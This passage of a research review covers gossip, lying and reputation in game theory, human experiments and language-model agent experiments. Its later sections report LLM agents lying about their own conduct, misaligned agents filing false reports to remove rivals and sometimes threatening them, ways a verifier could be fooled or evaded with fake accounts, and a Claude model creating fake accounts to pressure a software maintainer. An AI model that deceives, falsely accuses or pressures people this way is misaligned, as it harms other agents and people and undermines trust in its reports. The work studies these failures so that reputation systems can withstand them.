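Random errors in passing on opinions increase the amount of gossip needed. Errors that mostly turn bad reports into good ones can reduce it, sometimes below the amount needed with perfect transmission, because agents come to agree on favourable opinions. Under stern judging, a strong bias towards bad reports can also create agreement and so help when errors are frequent, but a mild one does harm. Under simple standing and shunning, a bias towards bad reports makes it harder to keep defectors out.

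These results do not show that liars are harmless, because every agent in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model distorts reports at the same low rate and in the same direction. Agents don't lie selectively to praise friends or accuse rivals, and they can't change how honestly they report.

Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) gave their agents stronger biases in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*. One kind of witness always reports truthfully, another always says its last partner defected, and a third reports real defections but says nothing about cooperation. Agents begin by cooperating about half the time and respond to what they experience and hear.

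When pairs met at random and agents cooperated more with partners who had a record of cooperating, truthful gossip produced about as much cooperation as personal experience alone. The other two kinds of gossip reduced cooperation. The third kind of witness never lies, so leaving out good behaviour was enough to reduce it. These witnesses keep the same motive throughout, so the simulation measures how much harm each motive does but not whether the motive would spread.

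### When a witness has a stake

Számadó and colleagues' witnesses have no interest in what happens after they report. Wu, Számadó and colleagues (2021), in *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies*, analysed witnesses who benefit or suffer when others do. Biologists call this fitness interdependence. A positive stake in someone means that the witness gains when that person gains, as with a relative or a business partner. A negative stake means that the witness loses, as with a rival. The witness's payoff is

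(stake in the actor × actor's payoff) + (stake in the audience × audience's payoff).

Suppose the audience can give up 1 to give the actor 3, and will help only if the witness says that the actor is a cooperator. The witness has a stake of 0.2 in the actor and 0.5 in the audience. If the audience helps, the witness gains 0.2 × 3 from the actor's benefit and loses 0.5 × 1 from the audience's loss, a net gain of 0.1. It will therefore call the actor a cooperator whether or not that is true. If its stake in the actor were only 0.1, the audience's help would leave the witness 0.2 worse off, and it would call every actor a defector.

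In this game, Wu and colleagues' condition for honesty about cooperators is the exact opposite of their condition for honesty about defectors, so a witness with fixed stakes is honest about one group and lies about the other, unless it is indifferent. It can be honest about both if its stake depends on how the actor behaved. For instance, a witness would praise actors who cooperated and accuse those who cheated it if its stakes in them were 0.2 and −0.1 respectively. Wu and colleagues suggest that anger may be a sign of a negative stake.

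The witness's honesty also depends on the game the audience and the actor are about to play. Suppose they each earn 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner earns nothing. The audience now does best by matching the actor's behaviour. With the original stakes of 0.2 and 0.5, the witness gets 2.8 from telling the truth about a cooperator and 1.5 from lying. For a defector, the figures are 1.4 and 0.6. The witness therefore tells the truth about both cooperators and defectors, whereas in the first game it lied about defectors.

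A witness can sometimes choose between honesty and lying without exact estimates of payoffs or stakes. Honesty is its best choice if the truth would help everyone in whom the witness has a positive stake and hurt everyone in whom it has a negative one, and lying is best if the truth would do the reverse. Errors in the estimates matter most when one stake favors honesty, the other favors lying, and the two nearly balance.

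Wu and colleagues assume that the audience believes every report. In the first game, an audience that knew the witness's stakes would ignore its reports, because the witness says the same thing about everyone. The analysis therefore shows which witnesses would be tempted to lie to a trusting audience, but not how long the audience would keep trusting them.

Modellers who let lying evolve must decide how to reward lies. In *When Less is More* (2025), senders are rewarded for misleading receivers, and receivers for getting the right information. Each player can copy only others in the same role. *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (2026) places players on a grid and examines when higher scores lead them towards or away from telling the truth. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* argues that gossips spread because others cooperate with anyone who can pass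 on their reputation. This would favour honesty only if gossips' reports depended on how others treated them, because nobody gains by cooperating with a gossip whose report will be the same regardless.

A report can also affect the witness's payoff without any direct reward. It changes how others treat the actor, which changes the reputations of those others and may eventually change how they treat the witness. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to account for these effects by modeling the other agents from public observations. The agent learned both how to treat others and what to report, with its own payoff as its only goal. It reached 99% of the benchmark for full cooperation, while standard learning methods settled on doing the same thing in every situation. The other agents followed fixed norms such as simple standing or stern judging,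 so the agent did not face other learners who might find lying profitable.

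## Experiments with people

Experimenters have tested how closely people's reports follow the theory. Simulated agents lie whenever their rules tell them to, but people have scruples about lying, limited patience for strategic reasoning, and opinions about those who lie to them.

### Telling the truth when lying pays

Crawford and Sobel's model predicts how much a witness with a known bias can convey. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested this with students in Los Angeles, never pairing the same two students twice. A sender saw one number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the true number. The sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by d, an amount both players knew.

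The table shows correlations, where 1 means two things move together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

| Sender's bias d | Truth and message: predicted | Truth and message: actual | Truth and receiver's choice: predicted | Truth and receiver's choice: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
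| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but with a bias of 1.2 or more they were more informative than the theory allows. With a bias of 4, the only equilibrium was babbling, in which messages carry no information, yet senders still revealed part of the truth.

Receivers also trusted the messages too much. With d at 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 would have averaged 71.6 points. Actual receivers averaged 65.8, while senders averaged 36.9 instead of the predicted 29.5. In 44% of the cases where the message was "5", the true number was 1. People showed no clear sign of learning, even in a session of 31 rounds.

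Cai and Wang explain these results by differences in how far ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe them. Senders who think a step further name the number they want, expecting to be believed, and receivers who think a step further subtract d from whatever they hear. About three-quarters of the participants fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. A dislike of lying could produce much the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

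Restricting the messages does not seem to be what makes senders reveal more than the theory predicts, or exaggerate. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* found that senders who wrote in their own words did both. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, studied senders whose interests only sometimes matched the receiver's. Some deceived the receiver even when their interests matched and honesty would have served them, and the researchers observed more miscommunication than earlier experiments had.

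How much people lie also depends on who gains and who loses. In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) had a sender tell a receiver which of two options would earn the receiver more. The receiver then chose without seeing the payoffs.

| Sender's gain if the lie worked | Receiver's loss | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% |

A fixed cost of lying can't explain the difference between the first two rows, because the sender's gain is the same in both. In *Deception*, Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) argue that guilt can explain the whole pattern if senders dislike letting down a receiver who expected to do better.

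In a simpler kind of experiment, people privately roll a die or toss a coin, and the result they report determines their pay. Nobody can prove that any one person lied, but researchers can compare a group's reports with what chance would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For example, if the maximum payment were $1 and honest reports would earn an average of 50 cents, people would take home about 62 cents on average.

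This share barely changed when payments were up to 500 times larger. But higher stakes increase lying in games like Gneezy's, as *Incentives and cheating* notes, so the measured effect of stakes can depend on the experimental method. Gneezy's game is closer to a reputation system because the lie works only if somebody believes it.

Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments with over 1,600 people to find out why they were honest. When the chance of drawing the better-paid result rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. People also lied less when the experimenters could see the true result, even though the procedure hid their identities. The explanations that fit these results combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. If witnesses have similar motives, they may be more tempted to make false accusations where defections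 are common, because an accusation looks less suspicious there.

### Lying about third parties

In a 2007 experiment by Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues, people playing a game of indirect reciprocity wrote gossip about one another. Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, cite it among the experiments in which gossip closely matched what players had done. But the writers had no reason to lie. The experiment shows that people can pass on useful information in a few words, but not whether they would do so when a rival would benefit.

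In 2018, Miguel Fonseca and Kim Peters examined less reliable gossip using a trust game. An investor receives 10 tokens and may send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. The investor breaks even if the trustee returns a third of the tripled amount. The investor then tells the trustee's next partner what happened, so the trustee is the actor and the investor is the witness.

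Gossip did less to support cooperation when players knew that many messages would describe the wrong person. About a fifth of messages were also false when witnesses could write what they liked, but Fonseca and Peters found no evidence that these lies made gossip less effective. With fewer than 80 people in each condition, they could have missed a modest effect.

Peters and Fonseca (2020), in *Truth, Lies and Gossip*, repeated the test with 320 people and gave some of them a reason to lie. Each group had eight investors and eight trustees, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. In half the groups, the investors were split into two teams, and each member of the team that earned more received a bonus of A$5. In these groups, a witness could help their own team by misleading a member of the other.

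| | No competition | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| False messages to the witness's own team | 21% | 20% |
| False messages to the other team | 19% | 43% |
| Share of tokens that trustees returned | 37% | 34% |

Many of the lies were large. When the deal was real, false accusers claimed that the trustee had returned 3.4 tokens on average, when the true average was 8.7. Of the 828 false messages, 316 (38%) described a deal with a trustee to whom the witness had sent nothing. Invented encounters are therefore common enough, at least in this game, that it is worth checking whether the two parties really traded.

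Investors partly recognised the risk of false reports. Without competition, they sent 5.2 more tokens when told that the trustee had returned half the tokens than when told that the trustee had returned none. With competition, this difference fell to 3.4 tokens when the message came from a team-mate and 1.7 when it came from a rival. Team-mates' messages lost influence even though team-mates were no less honest than witnesses in the other groups.

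Peters and Fonseca expected that lies would make investors ignore gossip, that trustees would then keep more for themselves, and that investors would in turn stop trusting them. The results supported only the first of these predictions. The difference in what trustees returned was small and could easily be due to chance, and investors sent about as much in both kinds of group.

This is weaker evidence for the robustness of gossip than it may seem, because the trustees didn't know about the contest between investors. When asked, they said they expected messages to affect how they were treated about as much as trustees in the other groups did. Peters and Fonseca note that, in earlier experiments, actors quickly took advantage when told that gossip was unreliable. In a market that lasts longer than 20 rounds, actors might find out for themselves that gossip is unreliable.

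Some of the lies also did little damage. Peters and Fonseca distinguish exaggeration, such as making a generous trustee sound even more generous, from misrepresentation, which presents a trustworthy trustee as untrustworthy or the reverse. Witnesses said they exaggerated to help the next investor or to give the trustee what that person deserved, and misrepresented to harm the next investor. Most of the extra lies to rivals were misrepresentations.

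Trustworthy trustees earned as much after an exaggeration as after the truth, and less after a misrepresentation. But investors who met a trustworthy trustee did better after hearing the truth than after hearing an exaggeration. Even without competition, witnesses preferred lies that made trustees look worse. If that preference holds elsewhere, it will tend to raise the false accusation rate.

### Catching liars and punishing them

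A witness has less to gain from lying if the audience later recognises the lie and treats the witness worse for it. In *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, Fonseca and Peters (2021) tested whether audiences do both. In the main experiment, 160 students played 24 rounds as investors against strategies that other students had written. The top half of each group of eight earned a bonus, and 36% of messages were false. Investors rated each message's accuracy when they first read it and again after dealing with the trustee.

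Before the deal, they were suspicious of claims that differed greatly from the average. This helped them doubt false praise of untrustworthy trustees, but it also led them to rate false accusations against trustworthy trustees as more accurate than the truth.

With experience, investors got better at telling false messages from true ones. On a honesty scale from 0 to 100, they rated false praise of untrustworthy trustees 34 points lower than true messages, and false accusations against trustworthy trustees 22 points lower. If a rating above 50 counts as judging a message honest, investors were right 62% of the time. Fonseca and Peters compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, but believing every message would have done about as well, because about 64% of messages were true.

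False accusations were harder to detect than false praise, probably because investors who believed an accusation sent little or nothing and so had less chance to find out whether it was true.

At the end, each investor played another trust game, this time with the witness who had sent the last message. The table shows how many of their 10 tokens investors sent.

| What the witness had done | Tokens sent to the witness |
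|---|---|
| Told the truth about a trustworthy trustee | 5.9 |
| Made a trustworthy trustee look worse | 3.5 |
| Told the truth about an untrustworthy trustee | 2.8 |
| Made an untrustworthy trustee look better | 4.4 |

Witnesses who truthfully reported bad behaviour received the least. Only 22 witnesses gave false praise, so the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. But witnesses who gave truthful praise clearly earned more than those who gave truthful criticism. Investors also trusted witnesses more if their messages were favourable, even after Fonseca and Peters allowed for how accurate investors thought the messages were and how much they had earned.

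In a separate test, 82 adults who had learned that some witnesses lied made hypothetical decisions after 12 messages. They punished harmful lies more consistently. Compared with truthful witnesses, those who made a trustworthy trustee look worse received about 2.2 fewer tokens, and those who made an untrustworthy trustee look better received about 1.5 fewer. Truthful critics still received about one token less than truthful admirers.

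Morris's advisers avoided some honest messages that would have made them look biased. The students' reaction could also discourage honest accusations, but simply because people dislike whoever brings bad news. An operator who lets audiences rate witnesses might therefore reward witnesses for giving praise.

People punish deception when they are sure of it. Brandts and Charness (2003), in *Truth or Consequences*, let one player announce a move before both players chose, and the other could pay to punish afterwards. Players were more than twice as likely to punish an unfavourable move if it followed a deceptive message. The player who could punish saw both the message and the move, whereas people who hear gossip have to infer a lie from how the person it describes behaves later.

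### Competing for a good name

Witnesses may also compete for reputation itself. Samu and colleagues studied this with 160 people in Budapest. The game was much the same as in Samu and Takács's test of second opinions, with happy, neutral and sad faces as messages. In some sessions, participants had a limited number of trust points to give one another, so a higher score for one player left fewer points for the others. In some, players also gained or lost money according to their average score.

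Cooperation rose significantly only when points were both limited and worth money. It went from 21% in the rounds without gossip to 33% in the first round with gossip, then fell back. Most messages matched what witnesses had seen, but players with high scores attracted more criticism in this condition than in the others, which suggests that some witnesses were trying to bring down the leaders. With only eight sessions divided among four conditions, differences between conditions are uncertain.

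Sending a face was free, so the experiment does not show whether people report more honestly when reporting costs them something. Samu and colleagues cite work by Matthew Feinberg in which people gossiped even at substantial cost to themselves. Some witnesses may therefore still report if they are charged a fee, though that doesn't mean the fee would keep out liars.

Competition had a different effect in *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* (Giardini, Vilone and colleagues, 2021). 160 students in Valencia played in groups of four, each deciding how many of 50 points to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5 and shared it out equally. After each of two blocks of ten rounds, players had five minutes to tell others who "cooperates" and who "does not cooperate". Two leaders then picked teams for a final round. In the competitive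 version, only the team that contributed more earned money for that round.

Competition increased contributions without producing a general rise in lying. Of the messages that began "I know that", 62% were true and 22% were false, and most of the rest were about people the witness had never played with. Of the messages that began "Someone told me that", 39% were false. Giardini and colleagues suggest that liars use this phrase to avoid responsibility. Some of the supposed lies may have been differences of opinion, because the researchers counted people as cooperators only if they gave more than the group's average.

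The two kinds of competition gave witnesses different incentives. Peters and Fonseca's witnesses gained when a rival listener made a bad decision. In Valencia, players hoping to join a generous team had some reason to help the leaders identify generous people. This fits cheap-talk theory, in which the conflict of interest between witness and audience matters more than whether the setting is competitive.

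More generous players also sent a larger share of true messages in the competitive version, though not clearly in the other. Across both versions, this share was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra 10 points of average contribution. The link was weak, since contributions and treatment together explained only about 7% of the differences between players in the share of true messages.

### Gossip outside the laboratory

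Strangers in a laboratory exchange a few fixed messages, but most gossip passes between people who know each other. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, sent 309 people in the Netherlands four text messages a day for ten days, each asking about any gossip they had recently sent or received. They collected 5,284 reports soon after the events, which reduces the memory errors that affect an ordinary diary.

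People rated 63% of the gossip they received as definitely true. They believed it only slightly less when the witness had a conflict of interest with the actor or with them, whereas Peters and Fonseca's investors had reacted much more strongly to messages from a rival. Hearing the same story from more sources made no detectable difference to belief.

One reason may be that people mostly gossip with friends. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants valued their relationship with the person they gossiped with at 71 and their relationship with the person they gossiped about at 48. A listener who shares the speaker's interests has good reason to believe what the speaker says. But two friends may also both dislike the person they are discussing, and then neither has much reason to seek out that person's account.

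Dores Cruz and colleagues did not check whether the gossip was true, and participants may have left out their own lies, so the study can't confirm the laboratory estimates of how often witnesses lie. It does suggest that many false reports would go unchallenged in ordinary life. When gossip made someone seem more trustworthy, participants also intended to help that person more, so what people believe probably affects how they behave.

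### What carries over to AI agents

The results that follow from incentives are the most likely to carry over to AI agents, because a witness has a reason to mislead a rival whether it is a student or a program. Software might spot lies better than the students, who did so poorly, because it can record every report and compare it with later dealings. It can't check a report this way if the deal never took place.

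The amount of honesty is much less likely to carry over to AI agents. An agent built only to maximise its owner's earnings would have no reason to give up three-quarters of the gain from a lie, and it might also learn to exploit trusting listeners over far more than 31 rounds. For such agents, the babbling that theory predicted in Cai and Wang's hardest case may be a better forecast than their students' behaviour. Developers could also train an agent to dislike lying more than most people do. Its honesty would then have to be measured directly, because it couldn't be inferred from the human figures.

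Human groups may also differ from groups of AI agents in how much their members vary, which averages don't show. A human group usually includes some people who tell the truth whatever the incentives, and their reports keep gossip useful. Thousands of copies of one model may all respond to the same incentive in the same way, so nearly all of them might be honest in one situation and lie in another.

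Low stakes limit the evidence on both people and machines. The bonus that doubled lying to rivals was worth A$5, and most of these experiments paid participants about as much as a cheap meal. Agents that place orders or award contracts could gain far more from a single false report. The die-roll studies found little effect of larger payments, but lies in those studies usually took money from the experimenter and never damaged anyone's reputation. In Gneezy's game, raising the sender's gain from $1 to $10 while keeping the receiver's loss the same tripled the share of senders who lied.

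## Experiments with language-model agents

Theory often doesn't determine what a witness will report. In the equilibrium Zhu and colleagues proved for public gossip, as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's, a recipient earns the same whatever it reports about the donor, so the proof can't be used to predict whether a real agent will tell the truth. Zhu and colleagues therefore also ran the donation game with agents built on eight language models.

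### Public gossip among self-interested agents

Each run had nine agents. Giving reduced the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Zhu and colleagues instructed every agent to be self-interested, rational and far-sighted, with a discount factor d of 0.99. After each decision, the recipient picked one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a short message about the donor in a log that every agent could read. The instructions described the game as endless, but each run stopped after 36 decisions, so each agent was a donor only four times.

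The table shows how often donors gave. In the last two columns, donors could also post their own account of what they had done.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip and self-reports | Self-reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 71% | 90% |
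| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 94% | 97% |

Six of the eight models never gave without gossip, but all of them gave at least 60% of the time with it. The last four models in the table, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, almost never gave when the last round was known, as the theory predicts. DeepSeek Reasoner also never gave when the discount factor d was 0.1, which is below the threshold of c/b = 0.2, but gave 80% of the time when d was 0.5. GPT-4o mini gave 96% of the time even with a known last round, so its giving is poor evidence that gossip had changed its incentives.

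The messages worked partly because the agents already shared a language. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's rate of giving fell from 98% to 20%. It rose to 99% when the instructions defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning. This fits Farrell and Rabin's argument that listeners start from the usual meaning of a statement.

Some agents sent false messages without being told to lie. An agent running on Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and one running on Qwen3 accused a donor of refusing when it had given. Neither agent had an obvious reason to mislead the others, so these may have been mistakes.

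To test deliberate lying, Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two liars. According to Zhu and colleagues, the more capable agents compared public messages with their own experience, discounted the invented criticism and refused to help the liars.

But these liars were easy to catch because they also refused to give, and everyone who dealt with them could report that. A harder test would be a witness that always gave but lied about its rivals, or a larger group of liars, since two agents can't outvote all the others.

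Self-reports were less reliable. A donor gains by claiming to have given whether or not it did, so the theory of cheap talk predicts that its claim will be uninformative. Llama 4 Maverick's reports came close to this. It gave 15% of the time and told the truth 15% of the time, as it would if it claimed to have given in every round. Qwen3 never gave and admitted this only 36% of the time. In one example, it reasoned that lying was worthwhile in the first round because later donors wouldn't know whether to believe it or the recipient.

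Adding self-reports lowered giving from 94% to 15% for Llama, from 73% to 22% for Kimi K2 and from 69% to 0% for Qwen3. Recipients could still report what had happened, so a second source of unreliable messages was apparently enough to undermine a system that had worked with one. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini stayed almost entirely honest and cooperative, apparently because they expected recipients to expose any lie.

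With only five runs per model, some of these rates are very uncertain; the standard error for Qwen3 with gossip was 24 percentage points. The instructions also reminded donors that the recipient would publish a permanent message that might affect how others treated them, which may have led agents to think about reputation when they otherwise wouldn't have. Since everyone read the same log, the experiment didn't test private gossip, where agents hear different stories and may disagree about who is good. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at both detecting and telling lies.

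Gossip may matter less when agents can choose their partners and remember them. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested RepuNet with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent wrote an evaluation of every partner, updated it after each meeting or piece of gossip, and decided whether to keep dealing with that partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated 93% of the time with the full system and 90% without gossip. The rate was 46% with gossip but no written evaluations, and 9% with neither.

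Ren and colleagues also found that about 90% of the gossip in a simulated energy-saving scheme was positive. Much of this praise was probably deserved, because around 85% of the agents took part in the scheme. But if agents are reluctant to criticise, some defections will go unreported and the detection rate will fall. The experiment had no planted liars, so it doesn't show whether the evaluations would stay reliable if some agents made false reports.

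### False reports that remove rivals

The recipients in Zhu and colleagues' study gained little by accusing anyone. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies agents that compete for rewards and can have one another removed. The agents must follow a set of rules, and each can report others for breaking them. A removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

They used three simulated environments:

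- In social media marketing, 16 to 64 agents write posts to promote products, and simulated users vote for the posts they prefer. The rules ban deceptive claims and discriminatory content.
- In the chatbot market, agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer. The rules ban harmful content and breaches of privacy.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake whose fish stock regrows. The rules require sustainable catches and honest reporting.

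Half the agents in each run were misaligned. In the main version, Ye and Steinhardt produced them by fine-tuning Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned reporting or competition. The other half used the same model fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. Each run lasted 15 rounds. A separate model, GPT-5 mini, judged which agents had actually broken the rules.

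Ye and Steinhardt began with the simplest mechanism, which removes every agent that anyone reports. In the marketing and chatbot environments, a much larger share of the misaligned agents' reports was false, so the mechanism removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as rule-breakers. GPT-OSS-120B, a model from another developer, behaved in much the same way after the same training. In the marketing environment, doubling the training examples from 10,000 to 20,000 increased the number of false reports.

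Ye and Steinhardt count a report as false if the judge hadn't flagged the accused, so their figures include honest mistakes. The agents' written reasoning provides better evidence of intent. Only misaligned agents wrote that they were using reports to eliminate competitors. In rare cases, they also sent private messages threatening rivals or urging others to report them, much like the extortion in Barron and Guo's model.

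In the fishery, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, whereas a fishing agent gains most from removing those that deplete the lake. Cheap-talk theory would predict this, since the witness and the group both want to stop overfishing. But every agent could also see what the others had caught, so the reports may have been accurate because offenders were easier to identify.

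In other runs, Ye and Steinhardt created the misaligned agents with instructions instead of training. In the marketing and chatbot environments, false reports rose only modestly when the instructions said to win at all costs but didn't mention reports. The number of false reports approached that of the specially trained agents once the instructions hinted at using reports as a weapon. In the fishery, agents told only to win filed so many false reports that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

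### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared the simplest mechanism with four alternatives:

- **Naive** removes every agent that anyone reports.
- **Checked** asks a small language model, the verifier, to examine the accused's recent actions, and removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** does the same, but removes the witness if the verifier rejects its report.
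- **RepVote** gives each witness a reliability score based on how many of its past reports the verifier accepted. It adds up the scores of those who report an agent and calls the verifier only when the total reaches a threshold.
- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote, but lowers a witness's score more for each additional rejected report.

Checked is vulnerable to repeated false accusations, because a witness whose report is rejected can try again in the next round. If the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of false accusations and its errors are independent, a witness that accuses the same rival ten times has a 65% chance of getting that rival removed. RepVote and EscRepVote make repeated attempts harder because each rejected report reduces the witness's influence.

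To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of rule-abiding agents removed. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance and higher scores are better.

| Environment and misaligned agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
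| Marketing, trained on unrelated bad data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, given hints about abusing reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, trained on unrelated bad data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
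| Chatbots, given hints about abusing reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, trained on unrelated bad data | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, given hints about abusing reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

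EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its worst score was 1.77. Backfire had the best score in five settings, all with agents that had received hints or instructions to abuse reports. Such agents lie so often that Backfire soon removes them. But it also removes honest witnesses who make a mistake or whose report the verifier wrongly rejects. In the chatbot market with specially trained agents, Backfire did worse than chance. An operator who doesn't know what kind of liar to expect therefore has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

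The exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern. Each is an average over eight random seeds. When Ye and Steinhardt reran some settings with four seeds to test different penalties, EscRepVote's first-row score with the original penalty was 3.40 instead of 2.76. So a gap of a few tenths between two mechanisms may be due to chance.

### How a witness loses its reliability score

RepVote uses a version of the beta reputation formula. Let V be the number of a witness's reports that the verifier found valid and I the number it found invalid. The plain score is

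(2 + V) / (3 + V + I).

A new witness starts with a score of 2/3, which is also the threshold for calling the verifier, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. A witness can offset lies with accurate reports, so one that files invalid reports a third of the time can keep a score of about 2/3 indefinitely.

One remedy is to count each invalid report k times. With k = 3, the asymmetric score is

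(2 + V) / (3 + V + 3I).

A witness can still settle at a steady score by lying at a constant rate, though the score is lower. EscRepVote prevents this by making the first invalid report count 3 times, the second 6 times, the third 9 times and so on:

(2 + V) / (3 + V + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + I)).

The table applies all three formulas to several records.

| Valid reports V | Invalid reports I | Plain score | Asymmetric score | Escalating score |
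|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 980 | 20 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 9,800 | 200 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

With ten reports of each kind, the escalating formula gives 12/178, or 0.07, compared with 12/23 under the plain formula. It also greatly reduces how many lies a witness can tell while keeping a good score. A witness that files 300 reports without ever letting its score fall below 2/3 can include 100 invalid ones under the plain formula, 42 under the asymmetric one and only 9 under the escalating one.

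The last two rows show that this protection also penalises an honest witness that is wrong 2% of the time. Its escalating score falls to 0.61 after 1,000 reports and 0.14 after 10,000, although its accuracy stays the same. The latter score is only slightly higher than that of a witness with 20 valid reports and 10 invalid ones. Ye and Steinhardt proved that the escalating score approaches zero for any witness with a constant rate of invalid reports. They present this as a defence against liars, but the proof applies equally to honest witnesses who make mistakes.

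At a 2% error rate, the witness's score first drops below the threshold at about its 800th report. After that, one report from the witness is usually not enough to trigger a check. At a score of 0.14, five reports are needed. So experienced witnesses would lose influence to newcomers, who start at 0.67.

A 15-round run could not reveal this problem, because an agent that filed one report per round with a 2% error rate would make an average of 0.3 errors. A witness's score falls much faster when errors are more common. If 10% of its reports count as invalid, its score falls below the threshold by the 30th report and reaches 0.36 after 100 reports.

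An operator could let old errors expire or make the penalty depend on the recent error rate. Either change would protect honest witnesses with long records but would let a patient liar recover its influence. The right balance depends on how often honest witnesses err, which these simulations were not designed to measure.

### Every score depends on a verifier

All the mechanisms except Naive need a verifier, and so do the reliability scores. V and I are counts of the verifier's verdicts, not of true and false reports. If the verifier rejects an accurate report, the honest witness loses influence. A liar who learns to fool the verifier can even improve their score by making false accusations.

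Ye and Steinhardt used a verifier with only 0.6 billion parameters to keep costs down. It could do the job because the posts, answers and catches were all on record. It would be much less useful for a private deal that left no trace. They acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could attack the verifier directly, which their experiments don't cover.

Reliability scores can reduce checking, but not always. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's computation than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings, and its use ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's. The judge that decided who had really broken the rules was also imperfect. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents.

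A liar with a ruined score could open a new account. Since a newcomer's report can trigger a check, each new account would give the liar another chance of a verifier error. In a July 2026 test that the UK AI Security Institute described in October, a Claude model created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Ye and Steinhardt kept the population fixed in each run, so their scores don't show how well EscRepVote would work against fake accounts.

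### Rating witnesses without a central verifier

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAPS, a system in which agents work together on questions and each decides for itself whom to trust. Each agent keeps three ratings of every other agent: one based on its own experience of that agent's work, one for how far it trusts that agent's reports about others, and one that combines direct experience with reports from witnesses.

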